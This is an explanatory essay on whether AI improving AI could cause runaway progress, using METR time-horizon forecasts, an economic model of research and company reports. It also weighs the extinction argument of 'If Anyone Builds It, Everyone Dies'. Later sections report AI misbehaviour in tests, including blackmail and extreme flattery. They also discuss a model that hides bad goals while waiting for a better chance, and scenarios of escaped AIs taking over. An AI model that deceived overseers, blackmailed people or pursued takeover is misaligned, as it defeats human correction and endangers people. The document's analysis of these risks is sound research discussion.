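The highest forecast is about 26 times the lowest, though all four start from the same number and use doubling times taken from METR's work. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon in November 2026 was only 20 hours, every forecast would slip by one doubling time, or three to seven months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the software business, extends METR's lines as far as a work year and treats the resulting dates as extrapolations that hold only if the trend continues.

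Checking the longer forecasts would be very expensive. Having four people attempt each of ten 2,000-hour tasks would take 80,000 hours of skilled work, while the people in METR's 2025 study worked 2,529 hours in total.

Extrapolations of this kind can underestimate progress as well as overestimate it. Using data up to April 2026, one group of researchers forecast that models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning would reach a time horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, although the estimate is rough because the tasks were so easy for it.

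### From longer tasks to superintelligence

The time-horizon trend comes mainly from tasks that a computer can score. Like Go and mathematics, these tasks are the easiest for models to learn. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with no clear feedback, but that scores on these tasks were rising at a similar rate. In November 2026 METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that the models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

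A model's time horizon also depends on which humans are timed. On some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for longer jobs, a task that takes a contractor a 40-hour week would take a maintainer between about two and eight hours. A model with a one-week horizon would then be much less able to replace an experienced employee than it sounds.

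Evidence from real workplaces supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. It finds that the tasks AI can handle at these companies are far shorter than forecast, and that at OpenAI their length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. These data directly test whether benchmark results carry over to ordinary work, and so far they do only partly, though the data cover just a few months and Anthropic has not released figures in the same detail.

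The evidence supports continued progress over the next few years. Losses have fallen along smooth curves as models have grown, the tasks models can complete have lengthened from seconds to days of human work in seven years, and the latest results show no slowdown on checkable tasks. Continued progress is not settled, because without a theory nobody can calculate where the curves will bend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that by 2030 progress could stall for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically.

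The step from this trend to superintelligence is contested. A horizon of six work years would still describe work that a skilled person could finish in six years. METR has no human times for tasks that no human can do, so its curve can't reach superintelligence however far anyone extends it. People who expect superintelligence soon would answer that a machine able to do years of skilled work could also do AI research. There is some evidence for this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Sceptics can point to the useless test designs, since choosing what to test is a large part of research.

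## The claim that AI improving AI leads to runaway progress

The idea that AI could speed up its own development comes from I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design even better ones and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

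Good's conclusion needs a premise he did not state, that each gain makes the next one easier to reach. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the successor designs one 5 percent better, the next designs one 2.5 percent better, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good said, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first.

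According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the process can run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents and computers, without any single program rewriting its own code, as long as the improvements from one round add to the ability to make the next. The paper also says that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that this is happening.

### When progress speeds up and when it fizzles

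Economists have a standard model of research that makes Good's missing premise exact. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

improvement per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of AI software, meaning how little computing power it needs to reach a given ability. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.
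- L is research effort.
- λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 52 percent faster, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once the software is twice as good, the same effort yields about 29 percent less growth.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises. But suppose AI does all the research, and that software twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. L then rises in step with A, and the formula becomes:

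growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Growth speeds up only if λ exceeds β. When A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, that factor is about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last. With β = 0.9 the factor is about 0.81, and each doubling takes about 23 percent more time. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the results soon diverge:

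| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 14.8 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 6 months | 8 years |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 30 years |

AI designs better AI in both columns, but progress accelerates only in the first. The doubling times in that column add up to about 15 years, after which the formula gives an infinite A. No real machine could reach an infinite A, because chips, electricity or something else would run short first.

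Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a weaker condition, in which AI can make progress accelerate even if human labour and computing power don't grow. The weaker condition is more useful to test because AI could become dangerous long before its capabilities became infinite.

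### Thorstad and the rising cost of ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth. One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. His evidence includes work by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, who reported in 2020 that research productivity had been falling in many fields. For example, continuing to double the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

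This evidence shows that β is greater than zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times. In the model, the pace stays steady when extra effort offsets the growing difficulty, so λ × 4 = β × 20, and λ was about five times β. If every doubling in chip density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated.

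Other fields seem to support Good's argument much less. Research effort in the United States has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, but productivity across the economy has not grown any faster. Productivity doubled far fewer times than research effort did, so β comes out well above λ. The answer for AI depends on whether AI software is more like chips or the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of software and AI algorithms which find that progress does not sustain its own acceleration when people do the research. Those studies do not show what happens once better software also supplies more researchers.

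Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance, for instance in chess and weather forecasting. A defender can reply that whether a gain is modest depends on the scale used to measure it. Because intelligence has no unit, nobody can say whether a given rise in a chess rating is a small gain or a large one. But the lack of a unit makes it equally hard to say that intelligence is exploding.

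His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to finish, a machine that writes code instantly can only double the pace. A cleverer machine won't help further unless it finds a way to run fewer or shorter experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list possible bottlenecks, including computing power for experiments, training data and the judgement to choose which ideas to try.

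### What companies measured before November 2026

Until 2026, people argued about the intelligence explosion almost entirely from models and historical comparisons. AI companies then began to publish figures on their own research, though many of these measure how much AI the companies use rather than how fast their research progresses.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In September, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures are based on ratings made by its own models. Even if accurate, they don't show how much faster the research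 went, because a model can take over work without speeding up the whole project.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon tests, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration.

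On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company expected overall progress to rise less than the amount of code and the number of experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

Nine days later, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI was to self-sustaining acceleration. In their main model, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI improves the software faster. The strength of this loop is the product of the two effects, so weakness in either can stop the acceleration. For example, if a 1 percent improvement in software raises capability by 0.6 percent, and a 1 percent rise in capability speeds up software research by 0.7 percent, the product is 0.42. Progress slows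 if this is less than β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β at 0.5, progress would therefore slow, but raising the second effect to 0.9 would bring the product to 0.54 and make progress accelerate.

To estimate the real values, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single score. They calculated that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. The actual figure since the launch of coding agents was about 9 percent. Because these percentages compound, at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, 9 percent per point would make research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, while 15 percent would make it about seven times as productive.

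Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they think the return has been rising. But the 9 percent figure relies on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be wrong. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at judging their effect. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

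On 28 September, a paper with 22 authors warned that the pace of progress could become hard to control. In some of its extrapolations, which it called tentative, AI would by mid-2028 be automating research projects that take months. Like the time-horizon forecasts, these extrapolations depend on how far the recent trend continues.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The closest look at a company's research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

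METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured improvement by scores on well-specified tasks, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, so the finding doesn't mean that Claude became twice as intelligent or that Anthropic's products became useful twice as quickly. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainest statement of the finding, that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

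Bot Mutiny gives several estimates from the report:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, perhaps nearer 1.3 or 3 |

The 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The choice of starting period also matters. If a company used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20, its pace has doubled. But if 10 was unusually slow and similar companies normally gained 14, then 20 is only about 1.4 times the normal pace. METR's reasons that it might have overestimated the acceleration include the possibility that Anthropic's early growth was unusually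 low and the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers. METR also notes that it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI. He concedes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace.

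METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent of it. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. This answers one alternative explanation that Todd proposed, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, for an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores. Todd also suggested that Anthropic had been behind its rivals and was catching up, which METR's finding about computing power does not rule out.

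Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive. If λ were 0.6, twelve times the research effort would make progress about 4.4 times as fast, more than double METR's estimate. Either the employees exaggerated or their faster work is being held up elsewhere, for example by waits to run experiments. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in the next twelve months, but it changed its view several times as it got more information, and it was not confident in its latest assessment.

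### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used that right. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that its findings depended on redacted material.

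Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, which would make the risks worse. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, although he found it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was accelerating the work. His reason for secrecy makes sense if the acceleration is real, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on the judgement of METR, whose own researchers disagreed before most settled on a factor of about two.

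Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who complained that the report "is missing too much". Critics have also questioned how independent METR can be when companies decide whether to give it access. Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, which the co-author declined, and METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw. None of this shows that the estimate is biased. Mowshowitz says the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team's expectations produced the result.

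People who accept the figure still disagree about what it means. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but she also called for far more concrete evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

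### OpenAI's smaller speed-up

Two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which used more data and reported a more modest result. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the main figures. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, the best models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's estimate for the period since late 2024 was 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is about 17 percent higher, although the two periods overlap and the comparison may hide a more recent change.

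By October, OpenAI's researchers were running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. The agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the doubled success rate may not be purely a gain in ability.

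The company also asked 101 employees in its research division what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team or 30 percent of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large gain, but far below the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

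People still supplied most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), the researchers credited every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

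### What would show an explosion

Progress can double in pace without continuing to accelerate, as an explosion would require. Suppose AI gives a company a one-time increase in research effort. With λ = 0.6, the company needs about 3.2 times the effort to double its pace. If effort then stays at that level and β = 0.5, the pace falls back to where it started once the software is four times as good. Hiring more people or buying more computers could hide the decline for a while.

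The values in the first column of the table, where λ exceeds β, do not predict a jump like Anthropic's either, because the software would have to improve a thousandfold before the pace doubled. If the pace at Anthropic really did double in about a year, then probably λ exceeds β by far more than 0.1, or AI has been taking over work that people used to do. Taking over work can raise the pace a great deal, but only until AI is doing everything. That point is still some way off, since METR heard at Anthropic that AI mostly assists researchers and does little of the research alone. The pace could therefore rise considerably further without becoming self-sustaining.

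To find out, researchers would have to see what happens when the other inputs stop growing. If Anthropic kept its staff and computing power constant and its pace still rose from two to four and then eight times the old rate, that would be strong evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. No company is likely to run that experiment while its competitors are expanding. Researchers could instead estimate how much each input contributed and subtract it. To make that possible, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

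The acceleration would also have to extend beyond tests. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training code run faster, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A company could get very good at raising its models' scores on AI research benchmarks while the models became only slightly better at medicine or management. That would not be the general leap Good had in mind, even if the narrow skills included dangerous ones such as hacking.

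Evidence from both Anthropic and OpenAI supports the claim that AI already speeds up AI research, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The claim that this will lead to runaway progress is contested. Even without runaway progress, doubling the old pace would fit ten years of progress into five, leaving people less time to prepare. The case for runaway progress would be much stronger if the pace at Anthropic doubled again by the end of 2027, OpenAI showed the same pattern, and outsiders could check the data. Thorstad would probably be right if companies kept adding AI labour but their progress returned to its earlier rate.

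## The book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the charge that it is untestable

If AI does speed up its own development, the danger depends heavily on the goals of the resulting systems. The best-known argument that those goals would be lethal comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They expect a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods to kill every human being, regardless of who builds it or what the builders intend. Critics object that no evidence could count against the argument, which would put it outside science.

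### From training to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the fact that companies can train an AI without understanding the thinking that develops inside it. They write that engineers "failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it," a passage the journalist Timothy Lee quotes in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a superintelligence would pursue ends of its own. To finish a long and difficult task, a machine has to keep working toward a result when obstacles come up. It can do this without feelings, as a chess program does when it defends its queen.

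Training rewards a model's behavior regardless of the reasons behind it. Suppose a company trains an assistant to satisfy customers, and in every training example the honest answer is also the one customers like. An assistant that values honesty and one that values approval would give the same answers and get the same scores. Their answers would differ only later, when a customer wanted to hear something false.

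The book's main illustration is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and sweet food, not people who want as many descendants as possible. The difference hardly mattered until people invented contraception. Women worldwide now have a little over two children on average, down from about five in the 1960s. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences would be almost impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

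In the book's argument, human extinction follows from instrumental convergence. Soares told Scripps News that if escaped AIs did not care about people and had any goal that more computers would help them achieve, they would by default make the world uninhabitable for us. In the book's online supplement, he and Yudkowsky describe machines that cover the Earth with their own infrastructure and give off enough waste heat to boil the oceans.

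Yudkowsky and Soares also think engineers would get only one try with an AI strong enough to kill everyone. People can test and correct an AI while it is weaker, but once it is that strong, a single mistake would be fatal. Methods developed on weak systems would therefore have to work on a strong one the first time.

### The authors' answers about intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares note on the supplement's page *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. They argue that something about human brains explains this difference even if no one can define it, just as a forest fire burns people who know no chemistry. They use "intelligence" as a label for abilities they group into predicting and steering the world.

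*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* offers an exact measure of prediction, the logarithmic score that engineers use to train language models. Steering has no agreed measure, as the problems with Legg and Hutter's formula showed, but the book's argument doesn't depend on one.

To show that human intelligence is nowhere near the physical limit, they compare the speeds of computers and brains in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If imitating one firing took a thousand transistor operations in a row, the machine would still think at least 10,000 times faster than a person:

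1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

At that speed, a year of human thought would take about 53 minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares use the figure to illustrate what physics permits, not to make a prediction, and they know of no agreed estimate of what it takes to simulate the process that determines whether a neuron fires. Thinking faster also doesn't make a cell culture grow faster.

They add that small advantages in technology and planning have often been enough for conquest, and cite the Spanish conquistadors as an example. In Mexico, though, the Spanish victory also owed much to smallpox and many thousands of local allies. That fits Grace's view that power comes largely from resources and cooperation.

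### Where training resembles evolution

Training and natural selection have a similar structure, which *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes as an outer procedure that edits an inner one. When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, the training algorithm edits the program that takes in the screen and selects moves. In human history, natural selection edited the brain. Neither outer procedure works from a plan, and both can produce machinery that nobody designed or understands.

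Natural selection and gradient descent differ in how finely they can edit. Natural selection can change only genes. The human genome contains about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, the brain would hold about 17,000 times as much information as the genome, so genes can't specify a person's wishes in detail. People acquire most of that detail by learning. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that what an animal learns in its lifetime dies with it.

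Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, directly adjusts every weight in a network. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, infer from this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that training controls behaviour far more closely than evolution could. They compare training to a human upbringing, in which someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

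Medieval banking shows a weakness in that example. The Church condemned lending at interest for centuries, but Italian bankers who had grown up with that teaching hid the interest in currency exchanges. They could repeat the teaching, and many may have believed it, but it did not fully control what they did. Another weakness is that children are born with social instincts, and nobody knows whether training gives an AI anything equivalent.

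AI developers have another advantage over evolution because they can penalise behaviour they dislike, as Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Evolution could not select against a taste for ice cream because our ancestors never encountered any. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training to selective breeding. Breeders who wanted friendly dogs mostly got them, though breeding for flat faces also produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe. By this analogy, developers should expect roughly what they select for, plus some unwanted side effects.

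*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes even the contraception example, arguing that it misdescribes what evolution selected. According to the post, evolution favoured particular traits, such as a desire for sex, and people still have them. On this reading, humans do what evolution selected them to do, and AIs should likewise do what their training selected. One commenter on the post accepted most of its facts about evolution but still thought the analogy reasonable.

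*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* responds to people who are reassured that many of us still want children. It argues that a small mismatch grows when an agent gains more power to pursue what it wants. A taste for sweetness, for example, did little harm when the sweetest food was ripe fruit, but became a health problem once people could build sugar refineries.

Yudkowsky and Soares know that the two processes differ, and *Resources for Chapter 4* lists their differences as one of the topics of the book's fourth chapter. Precise control over the weights doesn't remove the main difficulty they describe. If honesty and applause-seeking earn the same score throughout training, the score can't separate them, however precisely the weights are adjusted. The outcome then depends on which pattern the network learns more easily.

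We can't learn which one that is from evolution, because brains and neural networks learn in different ways. The analogy shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another, but not that this is nearly certain to happen in AI. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* argues that anyone who knows a little about deep learning should rely on that knowledge instead of the analogy, and that brains are a closer comparison to AI than evolution is.

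### Whether engineers get only one try

Strange goals would matter less if engineers could correct them as they appeared, as carmakers corrected unsafe brakes. Barnett and colleagues expect that they will. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off, but not powerful enough to take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in that middle range too, where people will be able to see what goes wrong. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models became much more obedient as the company found and patched problems, without a general solution.

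Yudkowsky and Soares answer by comparing AI to dragons. They argue that if adult dragons all turn on their keepers at once, it makes little difference whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows what effect slow growth would have.

The dragons do stand for a real problem, which is that engineers can correct only the faults they can see. An AI that behaves well may be safe, or it may be waiting for a better chance, as a borrower might repay ten small loans in order to default on a large one. But waiting is harder to sustain when there are many AIs. Every AI of middling ability would have to hold back, including any that overestimated its chances, and one early attempt would warn everyone. Gradual progress therefore weakens the argument, provided that people act on such warnings.

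Lee disputes a different step. He agrees that nobody can train an AI to follow instructions predictably, but he doubts that intelligence would give it the power to kill everyone. The book's "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to crack the secrets of DNA and design new forms of life. Lee finds this hard to reconcile with the book's claim that nobody, however clever, could have predicted that evolution would produce the peacock's tail. If living things are that hard to predict, he argues, even a superintelligence would need slow experiments.

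A superintelligence could still succeed without predicting everything. Apple growers can't predict in detail how a new variety will turn out, yet they get larger apples by trying many seedlings and keeping the best. But a week leaves very little time for such trials.

Lee also expects people to ask other AI models for help against a rogue one. This conflicts with his concession that nobody can make AI reliably obedient, because the helpers may be unreliable too. His defence can still work if the models don't all fail together, which is more likely if companies train them in different ways than if they all copy the same methods.

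### The charge that the book ignores evidence

Barnett and colleagues complain above all that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no evidence. The chapter on why training goes wrong has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but by their account effectively no empirical research. They ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence, not for evidence from a superintelligence itself.

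The supplement comes closer to providing evidence. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail in a test and extreme flattery of users, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, and that AI models do them rarely. The supplement page also has stranger examples, such as a model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. But the argument doesn't depend on the drives being alien. One reader of the Barnett essay pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

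The two sides also disagree about what friendly behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to a chatbot's claim to be friendly, because its makers trained it to talk that way. They argue that a model doesn't become a sea captain by playing one. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and that we dismiss this idea because we have no specific evidence for it.

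A defender of the book could reply that we know from experience that very few colleagues are poisoners, and that we have no such record for superintelligent machines. But the lack of a record also gives us no basis for assuming that most of these machines would be harmful.

Under probability theory, neither side can count one result of a test as evidence for its view and give the opposite result no weight. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to have strange drives or the intended ones. You expect a 90 percent chance that it will misbehave in a harsh test if its drives are strange, and a 60 percent chance if they are the intended ones. Misbehaviour then raises the probability of strange drives from 50 to 60 percent, and good behaviour lowers it to 20 percent. Yudkowsky himself wrote an essay about this rule in 2007.

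He and Soares follow the rule if they would let good behaviour in harsh tests count against their view. They seem committed to that, since they write that an AI's behaviour in strange, high-pressure situations reveals its drives. But they also warn that lessons from today's models may not transfer to a superintelligence, which might redesign itself. If the lessons don't transfer, the six examples of misbehaviour are weaker evidence, just as good behaviour would be.

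### A review of 81 academic papers

A popular book can leave out evidence that academic papers would include. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined how well the peer-reviewed literature supports its claims about AI and existential risk. (Some web pages credit the review to Milton Mueller, who is not one of its authors.)

On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 results, or 188 after removing duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

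Bareis and colleagues found bold claims with little support in the 81 papers they examined. Many papers treated AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness or similar mental states without explaining how a machine would acquire them. The papers very often calculated probabilities and dates. One argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI at about 0.05 percent if developers build on language models. Almost none discussed the chips, money, institutions and politics that AI depends on.

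Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by what a machine can do, so the criticism about consciousness doesn't apply to them. The criticism about material conditions does apply, since it resembles Lee's complaint that the book underestimates the resources and experiments a machine would need.

The review covers nothing published after September 2024, so it misses the book and most experiments on current models. It also leaves out preprints, books and blogs, although Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that such unreviewed writing dominates the debate and that critical scholars seem to publish outside the two databases. They describe most findings with words such as "many" and "some", so readers can't tell how common each fault was.

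They conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible risks that policymakers should put first. That goes further than their evidence, because a weak argument for a claim doesn't make the claim implausible. Philip Ball makes a related complaint in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that the real objection is to its framing rather than its numbers. The industry's influence is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't determine whether they are true.

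### What could prove the claims wrong

Khlaaf told Scripps News that she demands falsifiability "to avoid the nature of religious arguments", and Barnett and colleagues call the book's method closer to theology than to science. A forecast of extinction can still turn out to be false, although nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true. If someone built a superintelligence and people were still alive fifty years later, most of us would say the book's title was wrong.

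The claim is therefore falsifiable in principle, but only by building a superintelligence, which nobody should want to do as a test. Even if people survived, a believer could say that the machine had not acted yet, unless the forecast came with a deadline. Another reader of the Barnett essay argued that logical arguments about future risks don't need empirical evidence. That is true of mathematical proofs, but what gradient descent produces is an empirical question.

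Several of the intermediate claims are easier to test:

| Claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what a trained model wants | Researchers repeatedly find goals that colleagues have secretly trained into large models |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | Models keep to the intended goals in situations very unlike their training |
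| The mismatch grows with ability | More capable models misbehave less in harsh tests, even when they can't tell that they are being tested |

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and three co-authors, makes predictions that can be tested in this way. It describes the coming years in detail, and in one of its two endings AI kills everyone. It forecast that by the middle of 2025, AI agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming. The best models reached about 75 percent that summer.

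In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress, where they could measure it, had been about 65 percent as fast as they forecast. The scenario puts superintelligence around the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of the forecast pace, it would take about 49 months, until the spring of 2029. One year's ratio is a poor guide to the next three, but the predictions were precise enough to test, and the authors reported their error.

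These grades cover the speed of progress, not the goals AI systems will have, so a forecaster could predict every test score correctly and still be wrong about extinction. The later steps are also vaguer. Scripps News reports that even Larsen's most optimistic scenario, from *AI 2027* and a later report called *AI 2040*, ends with machines taking over at an unspecified point.

The claim that present training methods would give a superintelligence lethal goals is contested. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a good training score doesn't determine a model's goals, but evolution is a poor guide to how far those goals will differ from the intended ones, as critics point out. Justifying the phrase "vanishingly unlikely" would take much stronger evidence than the evolution analogy or the six examples can provide. The claim would gain support if successive models departed further from their developers'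 intentions in unfamiliar situations, even as training improved. It would lose support if those departures kept shrinking as models became more capable and researchers could rule out that the models were hiding them.

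## What a theorem, experiments and the Hugging Face break-in show about AI goals

Comparisons with evolution can't establish what a superintelligence would want, and some critics think nothing else does either. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) classes lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of power as observable risks of AI, and the misalignment of a superintelligence as a speculative risk with "zero empirical validation".

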